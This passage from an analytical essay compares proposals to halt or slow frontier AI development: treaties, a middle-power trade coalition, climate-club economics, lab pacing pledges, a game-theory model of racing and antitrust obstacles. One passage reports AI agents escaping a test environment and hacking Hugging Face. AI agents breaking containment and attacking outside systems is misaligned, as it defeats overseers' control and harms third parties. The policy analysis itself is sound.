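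Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. If he is right, a halt by the United States alone would gain more than the six months that Scher and colleagues guessed, because Chinese developers would find it harder to make further progress once they had caught up.

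Finke starts with a larger group, all the members of NATO plus China, and assumes that some states with weaker but still significant AI capabilities stay out. He thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, but uses the pessimistic case to test whether an agreement could survive it.

Finke's coalition includes the United States and the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea, whose companies make most advanced processors and much of the memory. A coalition based on the supply chain would include them. He also assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent growth in outsiders' compute.

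That assumption explains why Finke would make it much easier to leave. He recommends a five-year agreement, with a possible two-year extension, that members could leave with four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

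MIRI can ask withdrawing states to give 12 months' notice and disarm because it expects the coalition to stop outsiders from catching up. If MIRI is wrong, the coalition's members would be bound by the agreement while a holdout overtook them.

### What an indispensable member can block

A state that is essential to the coalition can refuse to join until it gets what it wants. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty still hasn't entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not. MIRI's draft would also give the United States and China vetoes that last after they join. If American intelligence agencies suspected a secret data centre in China, a challenge inspection would require China's approval. If better algorithms made the training cap too high, the head of the technical body could lower it for thirty days, after which either country could let it go back up.

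Scher and colleagues argue that these vetoes reflect power the two countries already have. Under the earlier draft, smaller states could have outvoted both of them, but the agreement would have collapsed if either had left in response. A veto also makes the limits harder to loosen, since one government can't raise the cap alone when its companies complain. Blocking an inspection would make the other side suspicious, and routine monitoring of declared facilities would continue. Finke suggests a partial remedy for his own agreement, letting a chosen subset of the signatories approve the move to its next phase.

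To explain why both countries would join, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals have often united against a greater threat. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the Western powers allied with the Soviet Union against Germany. MIRI thinks it may be enough for one of the two governments to be fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal and for the other to have serious doubts about building it. The historical comparison is weakest here, because governments in 1941 already knew that the German army existed, whereas today's governments disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous or even close.

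A deal can also leave too much undecided. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that Plan A has no actual decision procedures. That might make the plan easier to sign, but the two governments would have to work out how to settle disputes when they had already given up their freedom to race.

### Whether control over chips lasts

Control over the supply chain is useful only while governments keep using it, and American policy has changed quickly. A rule announced under President Biden sorted every country into three groups with different access to advanced chips. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal it. The administration did so, and in July it let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China that it had restricted months earlier, according to BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip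 exports to China*.

A treaty would probably be more stable than these rules, which one government could reverse by itself. It would also remove the main reason for the rules, since the United States restricts chips partly to stay ahead of China. The current restrictions cost American companies a large market, while under a joint halt the two countries would restrict sales to much smaller markets.

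If China becomes able to make advanced chips at scale, a coalition of chip-controlling states that excludes China loses much of its leverage, because outsiders can buy from Chinese companies instead. A coalition that includes China keeps its leverage as long as China also refuses to sell. Chinese progress in chipmaking therefore makes China's participation more important.

Chip controls may still fail eventually. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, and someone may build a supply chain that nobody can monitor. Plan A assumes that untrackable compute is about ten years from being feasible, and that the technology for verifying a deal would take one or two years to develop. MIRI proposes starting soon, while training still takes thousands of chips from a few factories, and restricting the research that would change this.

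### Coercing the outsiders

The penalties are most likely to fall on countries that never agreed to them. MIRI's draft justifies military action by citing the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs," and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it permits striking first. An unfinished AI model is much harder to describe as an attack than an approaching army is.

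Under the safeguards Scher and colleagues propose, a state that used force would have to try other measures first except in an emergency, publish its reasons, avoid harming civilians where practical, and stop once the threat had passed. It could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The Executive Council would review the action afterward. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States could presumably block a finding against a strike it had carried out.

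They point to Iran as a precedent. Israel and the United States have used both sabotage and airstrikes against nuclear facilities there, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Under Finke's scenario, five of the world's nine nuclear-armed states would be outside the agreement: Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Bombing a data centre in one of them could start the kind of war the agreement should help prevent. MIRI hopes that denying chips to outsiders would make such attacks unnecessary, which is a good reason to bring nuclear-armed states in early or cut off their chip supply before they have large stocks.

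Other critics of Plan A object to the monitoring itself, which they have compared to an "Orwellian dystopia." In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replied that the aim is for the United States and China to know where all the chips are, so that neither can cheat. Tracking chips in large clusters is less intrusive than watching everyone's computers, but under MIRI's proposal governments would also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work.

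States that join MIRI's agreement voluntarily would have little say in it either. The council could invite them to its discussions and would have to consider the amendments they propose, but it could reject every one. If France joined, for example, it would have to admit inspectors and give up large training runs, but it would have no vote on the limits unless the United States and China both agreed to add it to the council.

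## The case for starting with a coalition of middle powers

France would have more influence if it first wrote an agreement with other middle powers and the United States and China were brought in later. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed such an agreement. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, even if no superpower had signed.

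Scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. They usually look at a state's military and material strength, its regional influence, its conduct in multilateral institutions and how it describes itself, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Writers on AI often use the term for advanced economies that don't build their own frontier systems. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* lists Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. In this section, middle powers are states with enough wealth, people or industry to matter to the superpowers, but little chance of overtaking them in AI.

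Middle powers have reason to fear the AI race whoever wins it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power might ally with one superpower and hope that its ally still respects its sovereignty after winning. Conjecture and ControlAI call this the "Vassal's Wager." Even if the ally does so, the middle power has no protection if the ally loses control of its AI system.

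### Why 20% and 20%

Because of the threshold, a government that signs is promising to act only if enough others do. It can show that it is willing to act before it has to confront the United States or China, and it avoids the cost of trade restrictions that are too small to work. Conjecture and ControlAI chose 20% because they considered it large enough to put real pressure on a superpower but still reachable without one joining.

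Without the United States and China, the coalition would need roughly a third of the rest of the world's GDP and a quarter of its people. The table applies both tests to some possible groups, using approximate 2024 national figures at market exchange rates.

| Group | World GDP | World population | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17% | 6% | Neither |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Both |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | GDP only |
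| The group above, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | 35% | 21% | Both |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Turkey, Nigeria, South Africa | 10% | 30% | Population only |
| India, Japan, UK, Canada, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Australia, Indonesia | just over 20% | 29% | Both |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | 7% | 3% | Neither |

The EU and India could activate the agreement by themselves. If India refuses, the EU and its rich partners would have enough GDP but would still need other countries with more than 10% of the world's population. Adding Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria would leave them a fraction of a percentage point short of the population they need, and adding South Africa would put them over. But Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have already signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization and might not want to join a coalition that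 threatens China with sanctions.

Adjusting GDP for local prices would raise the seven developing countries in the fifth row from 10% of world GDP to roughly 18%, so one or two more members could take them past the threshold.

A bigger problem with the tests is that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (last row) fail both by a wide margin, yet could disrupt the supply of advanced chips more than most of the groups that pass. GDP is a reasonable guide to how much trade a coalition can withhold, but population is a poor one. In practice, the population test mainly requires a coalition to include India or several other large developing countries. That might give the agreement more legitimacy, but it also adds governments that have to agree before anything happens.

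### How the coalition would grow

Coalition members would accept limits and monitoring like those MIRI has drafted. Conjecture and ControlAI add a way to press other states to accept them too.

Once the agreement took effect, members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, which limited trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, are precedents for such trade restrictions.

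The agreement would list red lines for AI research and development and set harsher penalties for outside states that crossed them. The penalties would increase with the danger of the line crossed, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

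Members would take each step together, which Conjecture and ControlAI call escalation in unison. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling lithography machines to American suppliers, the United States could retaliate against the Netherlands alone. With 28 countries imposing the same penalty on the same day, it would have to spread its retaliation across all of them or single out one that had done no more than the others. Publishing the schedule would also let the superpowers know in advance what penalty each step towards superintelligence would bring.

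As the coalition grows, countries have more to lose by staying outside and more markets to gain by joining. Suppose the EU and India begin with 21% of world GDP. If the United States joined, the coalition would have about 47%, and China would face isolation from nearly half the world economy. If China joined first, the United States would face a coalition with about 38%. Each superpower could therefore seriously damage the other by joining, and would have reason to worry that the other might join first. Conjecture and ControlAI hope this would turn the AI race into a rush to join the coalition.

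But the first superpower to join would also have to stop its own frontier development. The other superpower would lose its export markets and its main competitor at the same time. If it thought it could build superintelligence before the isolation did much harm, it might prefer to continue its own development.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Economists have studied a similar strategy for climate change. In any international climate agreement, a country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts, while other countries get most of the benefit. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) showed that a country acting alone would set a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25, a country with 4% of world output would choose a price of $1.

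Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

In one example, the carbon price is $25 and the United States is deciding whether to join a club that includes every other high-income country. The table shows the annual gains and losses for the United States in billions of 2011 dollars.

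| Tariff on non-members | If the US joins | If the US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

With no tariff, the United States does better by letting others cut emissions. With a 4% tariff on non-members, it loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out of the coalition and gains $36.7 billion from trade if it joins, because it can then impose the tariff on the countries still outside.

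Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of tariff and carbon price. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff was enough to obtain all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff obtained nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region. With medium tariffs, a $100 target price led to a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most countries chose to pay the tariff rather than join.

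That last result is the most relevant to AI. A halt would require a superpower to give up something it may value far more than cheap energy. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The $15.6 billion loss in Nordhaus's example is about 2% of that. Countries without a frontier developer would lose little from a halt and might join quickly, but the two countries that matter most would lose the most.

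Nordhaus's tariffs also have an advantage over embargoes because, in his model, a modest tariff benefits the countries that impose it, so members want to enforce it. Most sanctions hurt both sides. Nordhaus gave the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which raise energy prices in Europe. A country that refused American AI services or stopped selling chips to American companies would hurt itself too, so it would have a reason to leave the sanctions to others.

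The model also assumes that non-members don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to forbid retaliation, which would be difficult when the target is a superpower. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allowed non-members to retaliate with trade taxes and still found that a club could bring in every country if the carbon price it required wasn't too high. They set each club's carbon price at the highest level that every country would accept, which depended on who started the club.

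- A club started by the EU alone achieved 33% of the best possible cut in emissions.
- With the United States as a founder too, the price could reach $53 a ton, and the cut was about 45% of the best possible.
- With China as well, the price could reach $89, and the cut was 68% of the best possible.

A club can work without a superpower among its founders, but it has to set a weaker target. A climate club can lower its carbon price and still achieve a useful, though smaller, cut in emissions. An AI coalition could also weaken its target, perhaps by raising its cap on training runs, but a cap high enough to allow superintelligence would fail at its main purpose.

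The same model suggests that narrow trade measures would achieve little. The EU already charges for the carbon in some imports, and *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* notes that EU institutions hope this will push other countries towards stricter climate policies. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that even the best-designed carbon border taxes would deliver only 3.4% of what globally optimal carbon pricing could. Restricting only AI services may be similarly weak. Threatening to cut off unrelated trade is more powerful, but members would find that threat the hardest to carry out.

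### Whether the members could withstand pressure

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, called the Conjecture and ControlAI paper "admirably honest" about what influencing the superpowers would take, but thought governments would never agree to it. Each member would have to commit fully, with no way to back out, and could expect a large reward for defecting.

The United States could approach governments one at a time, offering that reward or threatening punishment. Brookings expects even a much milder middle-power project to provoke an American reaction. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage members. Taiwan would be especially exposed because it relies on American support against China.

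There are already signs of such pressure. The United States leads a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling signatories they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings thought the letter's likely target was China's new organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers.

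The researchers concede that the first version of their proposal did not deal with this problem. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but the remaining members would have to impose them while under American pressure themselves. Heavier penalties would also make governments more reluctant to sign. Their better answer is that the coalition needs leaders who really believe in the danger. It would be hard to bribe a government that expects superintelligence to end its country's independence even in the best case. But then the agreement needs many governments to share this belief, in addition to 20% of GDP, and few have expressed it.

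#### Dependence on American and Chinese AI

Members would also have to give up AI services that their companies and public agencies use every day. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) called smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" and predicted that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make them more dependent.

In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, Mythos's more limited public version, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

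Dependence on foreign AI makes the coalition riskier to join, but also gives countries a reason to want one. A government that expects Washington to cut it off anyway has less to lose by joining. The United States also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, memory, wafers and other materials. Leicht agrees that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have "real leverage," but says that using it would be economically suicidal. Stopping new supplies would quickly slow the growth of both superpowers' stocks of chips, though they would keep the chips they already have.

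#### A superpower close to winning

Sanctions work by making a policy do a government more harm than good. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away and would give them a decisive advantage over every rival, they might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. Penalties that escalate with the danger would then be harshest when those leaders cared least about them.

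Conjecture and ControlAI accept this, so they stress acting early and include self-defence as a last resort. They expect members to have to use at least some of the penalties. They think severe sanctions might at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, which would have a good chance of working. The deterrent is the least convincing part of the plan, because the United States and China have large nuclear arsenals and most possible members have none. A threat to attack an American data centre would be credible only if the members feared superintelligence more than war with the United States.

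### Other uses for the same leverage

Most other strategies for middle powers try to improve their position in the AI race without stopping it. Many rely on the same assets, so a government has to choose what to use them for.

Forethought has proposed that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China in return for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. To strengthen their bargaining position, they could host data centres, invest in AI companies and keep open the option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand switches that let them shut down American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes an option that involves less bargaining, in which a state would commit fully to one superpower's technology in exchange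 for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

Threatening to supply China can help members gain access, but it would undermine a halt, which requires withholding chips from both superpowers. The bargain would also encourage members to use more American AI, while Conjecture and ControlAI want them to restrict it. However, each state can start bargaining alone, without waiting for a coalition to reach a 20% threshold.

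In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers build frontier models together. They put the EU's share of world AI compute at only 5%, but think that pooled European and allied facilities could produce frontier models within a few years. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If the project succeeded, it would give its members an alternative to foreign AI and more weight in negotiations, but it would also add another frontier developer that any halt would have to cover.

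Brookings proposes a more modest version in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share computing facilities and concentrate on industrial AI and robotics, especially for hospitals, power grids and other critical services. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so would still depend on American suppliers. Brookings also advises against using the supply chain to apply pressure, because doing so might provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

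Others would have middle powers spend less effort on frontier models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht also wants these countries to prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, which they can do without American or Chinese consent.

Winter-Levy argues that the best choice depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access, and control over part of the supply chain is most valuable. A halt would also be easier then, because few developers would have to stop. If the gap is small, losing access matters less, but many more developers may be able to build a dangerous system.

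Governments seem more interested in independence than in a halt. In October, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) described a campaign by Canadian foreign-policy experts for a Middle Power Charter, under which Canada and the EU would defend their independence and cooperate on essential technologies. Together, Canada and the EU have about 19% of world GDP and 6% of world population. They would need India, or several other large countries, to activate the agreement that Conjecture and ControlAI want.

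## The case for an agreement among the leading developers

Only a few companies build frontier models, and they could agree among themselves to slow down, while a coalition of governments could take years to assemble. Five companies have less to negotiate than thirty states, and they don't need a parliament to ratify the result. If nobody else can build a more capable model for a while, an agreement among those five would slow progress at the frontier.

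People who favour such an agreement usually want to slow progress rather than halt it. A delay of several months might satisfy them, so it may not matter if developers well behind the leaders don't join.

### From a pause to a slower pace

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. On 4 June it published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems designing and building their own successors. In the essay, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too.

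A conditional commitment is a promise to act that binds only if a stated number or set of others also act. Anthropic's commitment to pause was weak because it only described what the company expected to do. It also set demanding conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to pause on the same terms, be able to check on one another, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

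Conditional commitments to pause work only if the conditions match, because no company has to pause until the most demanding condition is met. Suppose four American companies each promise to pause if the other three do. All four can then pause together. But if one of them also requires a Chinese developer to stop, and that developer refuses, the American company will carry on, and the other three will no longer be bound by their promises.

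In July, employees of the leading companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The petition said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

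akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison later reported 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The petition did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. OpenAI also endorsed the petition as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a passage in which OpenAI expected that the world might need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future."

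By September Amodei thought that point had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building new AI had sped up progress since the summer, and a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two, used for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

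1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

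His rivals answered quickly. According to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues' *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic," according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

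Amodei's plan was much easier to accept than a pause. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and he left the speed limit to later negotiations. A company could therefore support him in September without giving up any planned model. Letting evaluators in is still useful, because companies can't verify a slowdown without something like it.

At the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He now wanted legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. His opposition to a pause is hard to reconcile with the June essay, which supported giving the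 world the option of a temporary one. Perhaps Anthropic would still join a short, verified pause but would prefer a permanent speed limit.

### Who is at or near the frontier

Anthropic's offer in June depended on what other developers "at or near the frontier" did. The phrase could describe four companies or more than a dozen.

| Way of counting | Number | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who backed pacing in September | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Musk's SpaceXAI |
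| Largest users of compute in Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025 | 5 | The same four and Meta |
| A proposed pledge for employees, described below | 7 | The same five, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| Developers with a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations by mid-2025 | 12 | The same five, Nvidia, Mistral, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and two others |

The longest list leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, though both count as frontier developers under the pledge. An agreement that used training compute to decide who had to sign could miss a company that trains capable models with little compute. An agreement based on test scores would cover such a company, but only after it had built the model.

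Whether an agreement needs to include developers who are behind also depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, as Finke estimated, American companies could probably pause for three months and stay ahead. A two-year pause would need to include the Chinese developers, unless they depend so heavily on American progress that they would stall too.

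Anthropic's June conditions called for developers in several countries to take part. The second step of Amodei's September plan covers only companies in democracies, which makes the agreement easier to negotiate but limits how much it can slow development. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much companies in democracies can slow down, and that he thinks the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely.

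Open-weight models make the number of developers that must comply less stable. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. An agreement can stop a developer from publishing the weights of future models, but it can't recall weights that are already public. Each release gives other companies a more advanced starting point, so a company far from the frontier may get fairly near it within months. Axios reported a fear among American developers and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models were pushing advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control.

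Members of a pact could agree not to publish weights, but many companies value open release. In July, Anthropic declined to sign an open letter defending the practice. In a response that Willison quotes, the company said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Less distillation would benefit Anthropic commercially, but it would also leave the leading developers further ahead of everyone else, so fewer companies would have to join the pact.

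### A pledge by the employees

Employees could try to slow development without their employers' agreement. One proposal asks researchers to pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months once at least *N* people at each frontier laboratory have made the same pledge. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

The organisers would first survey researchers on which values of *N* and *K* they would accept. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each unnamed laboratory, so participants could see how close they were to the threshold without exposing one another. The proposal was partly inspired by a moratorium in synthetic biology, in which researchers voluntarily gave up work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

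The proposal's main advantage is that nobody has to stop work alone. But the threshold applies to each laboratory separately, so too few pledges at one would prevent a stoppage at all of them. Suppose the threshold, *N*, is 100 and there are seven laboratories. If 300 people pledge at each of six and 99 at the seventh, nobody stops, despite 1,899 pledges. Counting only the total would avoid this problem but could let one laboratory continue at full speed while the others lost hundreds of researchers.

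Signing a request to the government is much less risky than joining a walkout, so the roughly 1,300 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* don't show that the pledge would succeed. Participants could lose their jobs, and a foreign researcher on an American H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers at Chinese laboratories might face closer government scrutiny too. The organisers would also need a way to confirm that pledges came from real employees without creating a list that employers could obtain.

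The employees' leverage may not last, either, because a walkout slows research less as AI does more of the work. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its own AI model wrote more than 80% of its internal code.

### When two rivals would hold back

Two companies might slow down without any formal agreement if each expected the other to respond in kind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when slowing down this way would be in the interest of firms that care only about profit.

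In the model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. As the frontier moves further above the threshold, the chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard rate) may rise but never falls.

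If the firms have capabilities *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, the first earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*<sub>1</sub> − β*A*<sub>2</sub>). Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and its own capability has the larger effect because α is greater than β. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. They can pace, which means both moving at speed *g* and taking no risk, or they can race forever at speed 1. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth the same amount. There are two cutoffs:

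- If both firms slow from 1 to *g*, each gives up α(1 − *g*) of profit growth from its own progress but gains β(1 − *g*) because its rival has slowed too. Pacing is at least as good for both when the effective hazard is at or above the difference, (1 − *g*)(α − β).
- If the leader slows while its rival races on, the leader gives up the full α(1 − *g*) and its rival's behaviour gives it nothing back. It gains from slowing even then only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

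The table shows the results with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Values are per unit of current profit.

| Effective hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which can be stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (low) | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 (intermediate) | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.1 (high) | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

When risk is low, each firm does better by racing forever than by pacing, whatever the other does, so a voluntary agreement would fail without outside enforcement. When risk is high, unrestrained racing is unstable because the leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

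In the intermediate case, both firms would be about 16% better off pacing, but they can still end up racing. If a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down keeps it safe only until the rival catches up and the lead is gone. With an effective hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a temporary slowdown is worth 0.340 to this firm, less than the 0.345 from racing immediately. If the firm instead expects the rival to catch up and then pace, slowing down is the better choice, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

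A voluntary agreement is therefore most useful at intermediate risk, because it could change those expectations without fines or inspectors. The firms can also back it with a threat that both will race forever if either departs from the agreed pace.

However, the pacing strategy does not always lead the firms to pace. If the frontier is already far enough above the threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety research to catch up that it keeps racing. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or when firms are more willing to wait for future profits.

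#### Hidden capabilities

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so one company may speed up for months before a rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible, earns profit and causes risk only once it is deployed. A company that races secretly for the whole lag gains a lead equal to the lag times (1 − *g*). Its rival can then race too, but can't catch up.

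At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the lag in detecting cheating is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same numbers as in the table, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm could more than triple its profit if its rival did not advance. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09 units, enough for the firm to raise its profit by only about a fifth. The closer the risk is to the lower cutoff, the faster companies have to detect cheating.

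This supports the first step of Amodei's plan. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, could shorten or remove the lag by revealing progress before a model's release. This would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw. A company might accept an evaluator who reports dangerous incidents to the public but refuse one who tells competitors how fast its research is going.

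#### What two firms cannot show about a majority

The model has only two firms, so a majority means both of them. Its results can't establish whether four companies out of five would keep pacing while the fifth raced, or how many must hold back before the others follow. Its assumptions do imply, though, that any extra firm racing at the frontier would expose everyone to the hazard, so the others would benefit less from their restraint.

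In the model, a disaster also costs each firm only its own future profits, so a risk that society would find intolerable could still be too low to make two profit-maximising firms slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if firms took account of the wider damage. The firms in the model agree on the size of the risk and the position of the safety threshold, but real developers disagree about both.

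### The antitrust problem

American competition law could forbid the kind of agreement most likely to work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause looks much like one, since competitors would promise not to develop and release products.

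Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
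- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could find it illegal whatever its purpose.

As Felstead points out, the features that make a pause effective, such as commitments, notifications and penalties for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Under the weighing test, a larger combined market share generally counts against an agreement. So a pact that came closer to covering enough developers would be more exposed to a lawsuit.

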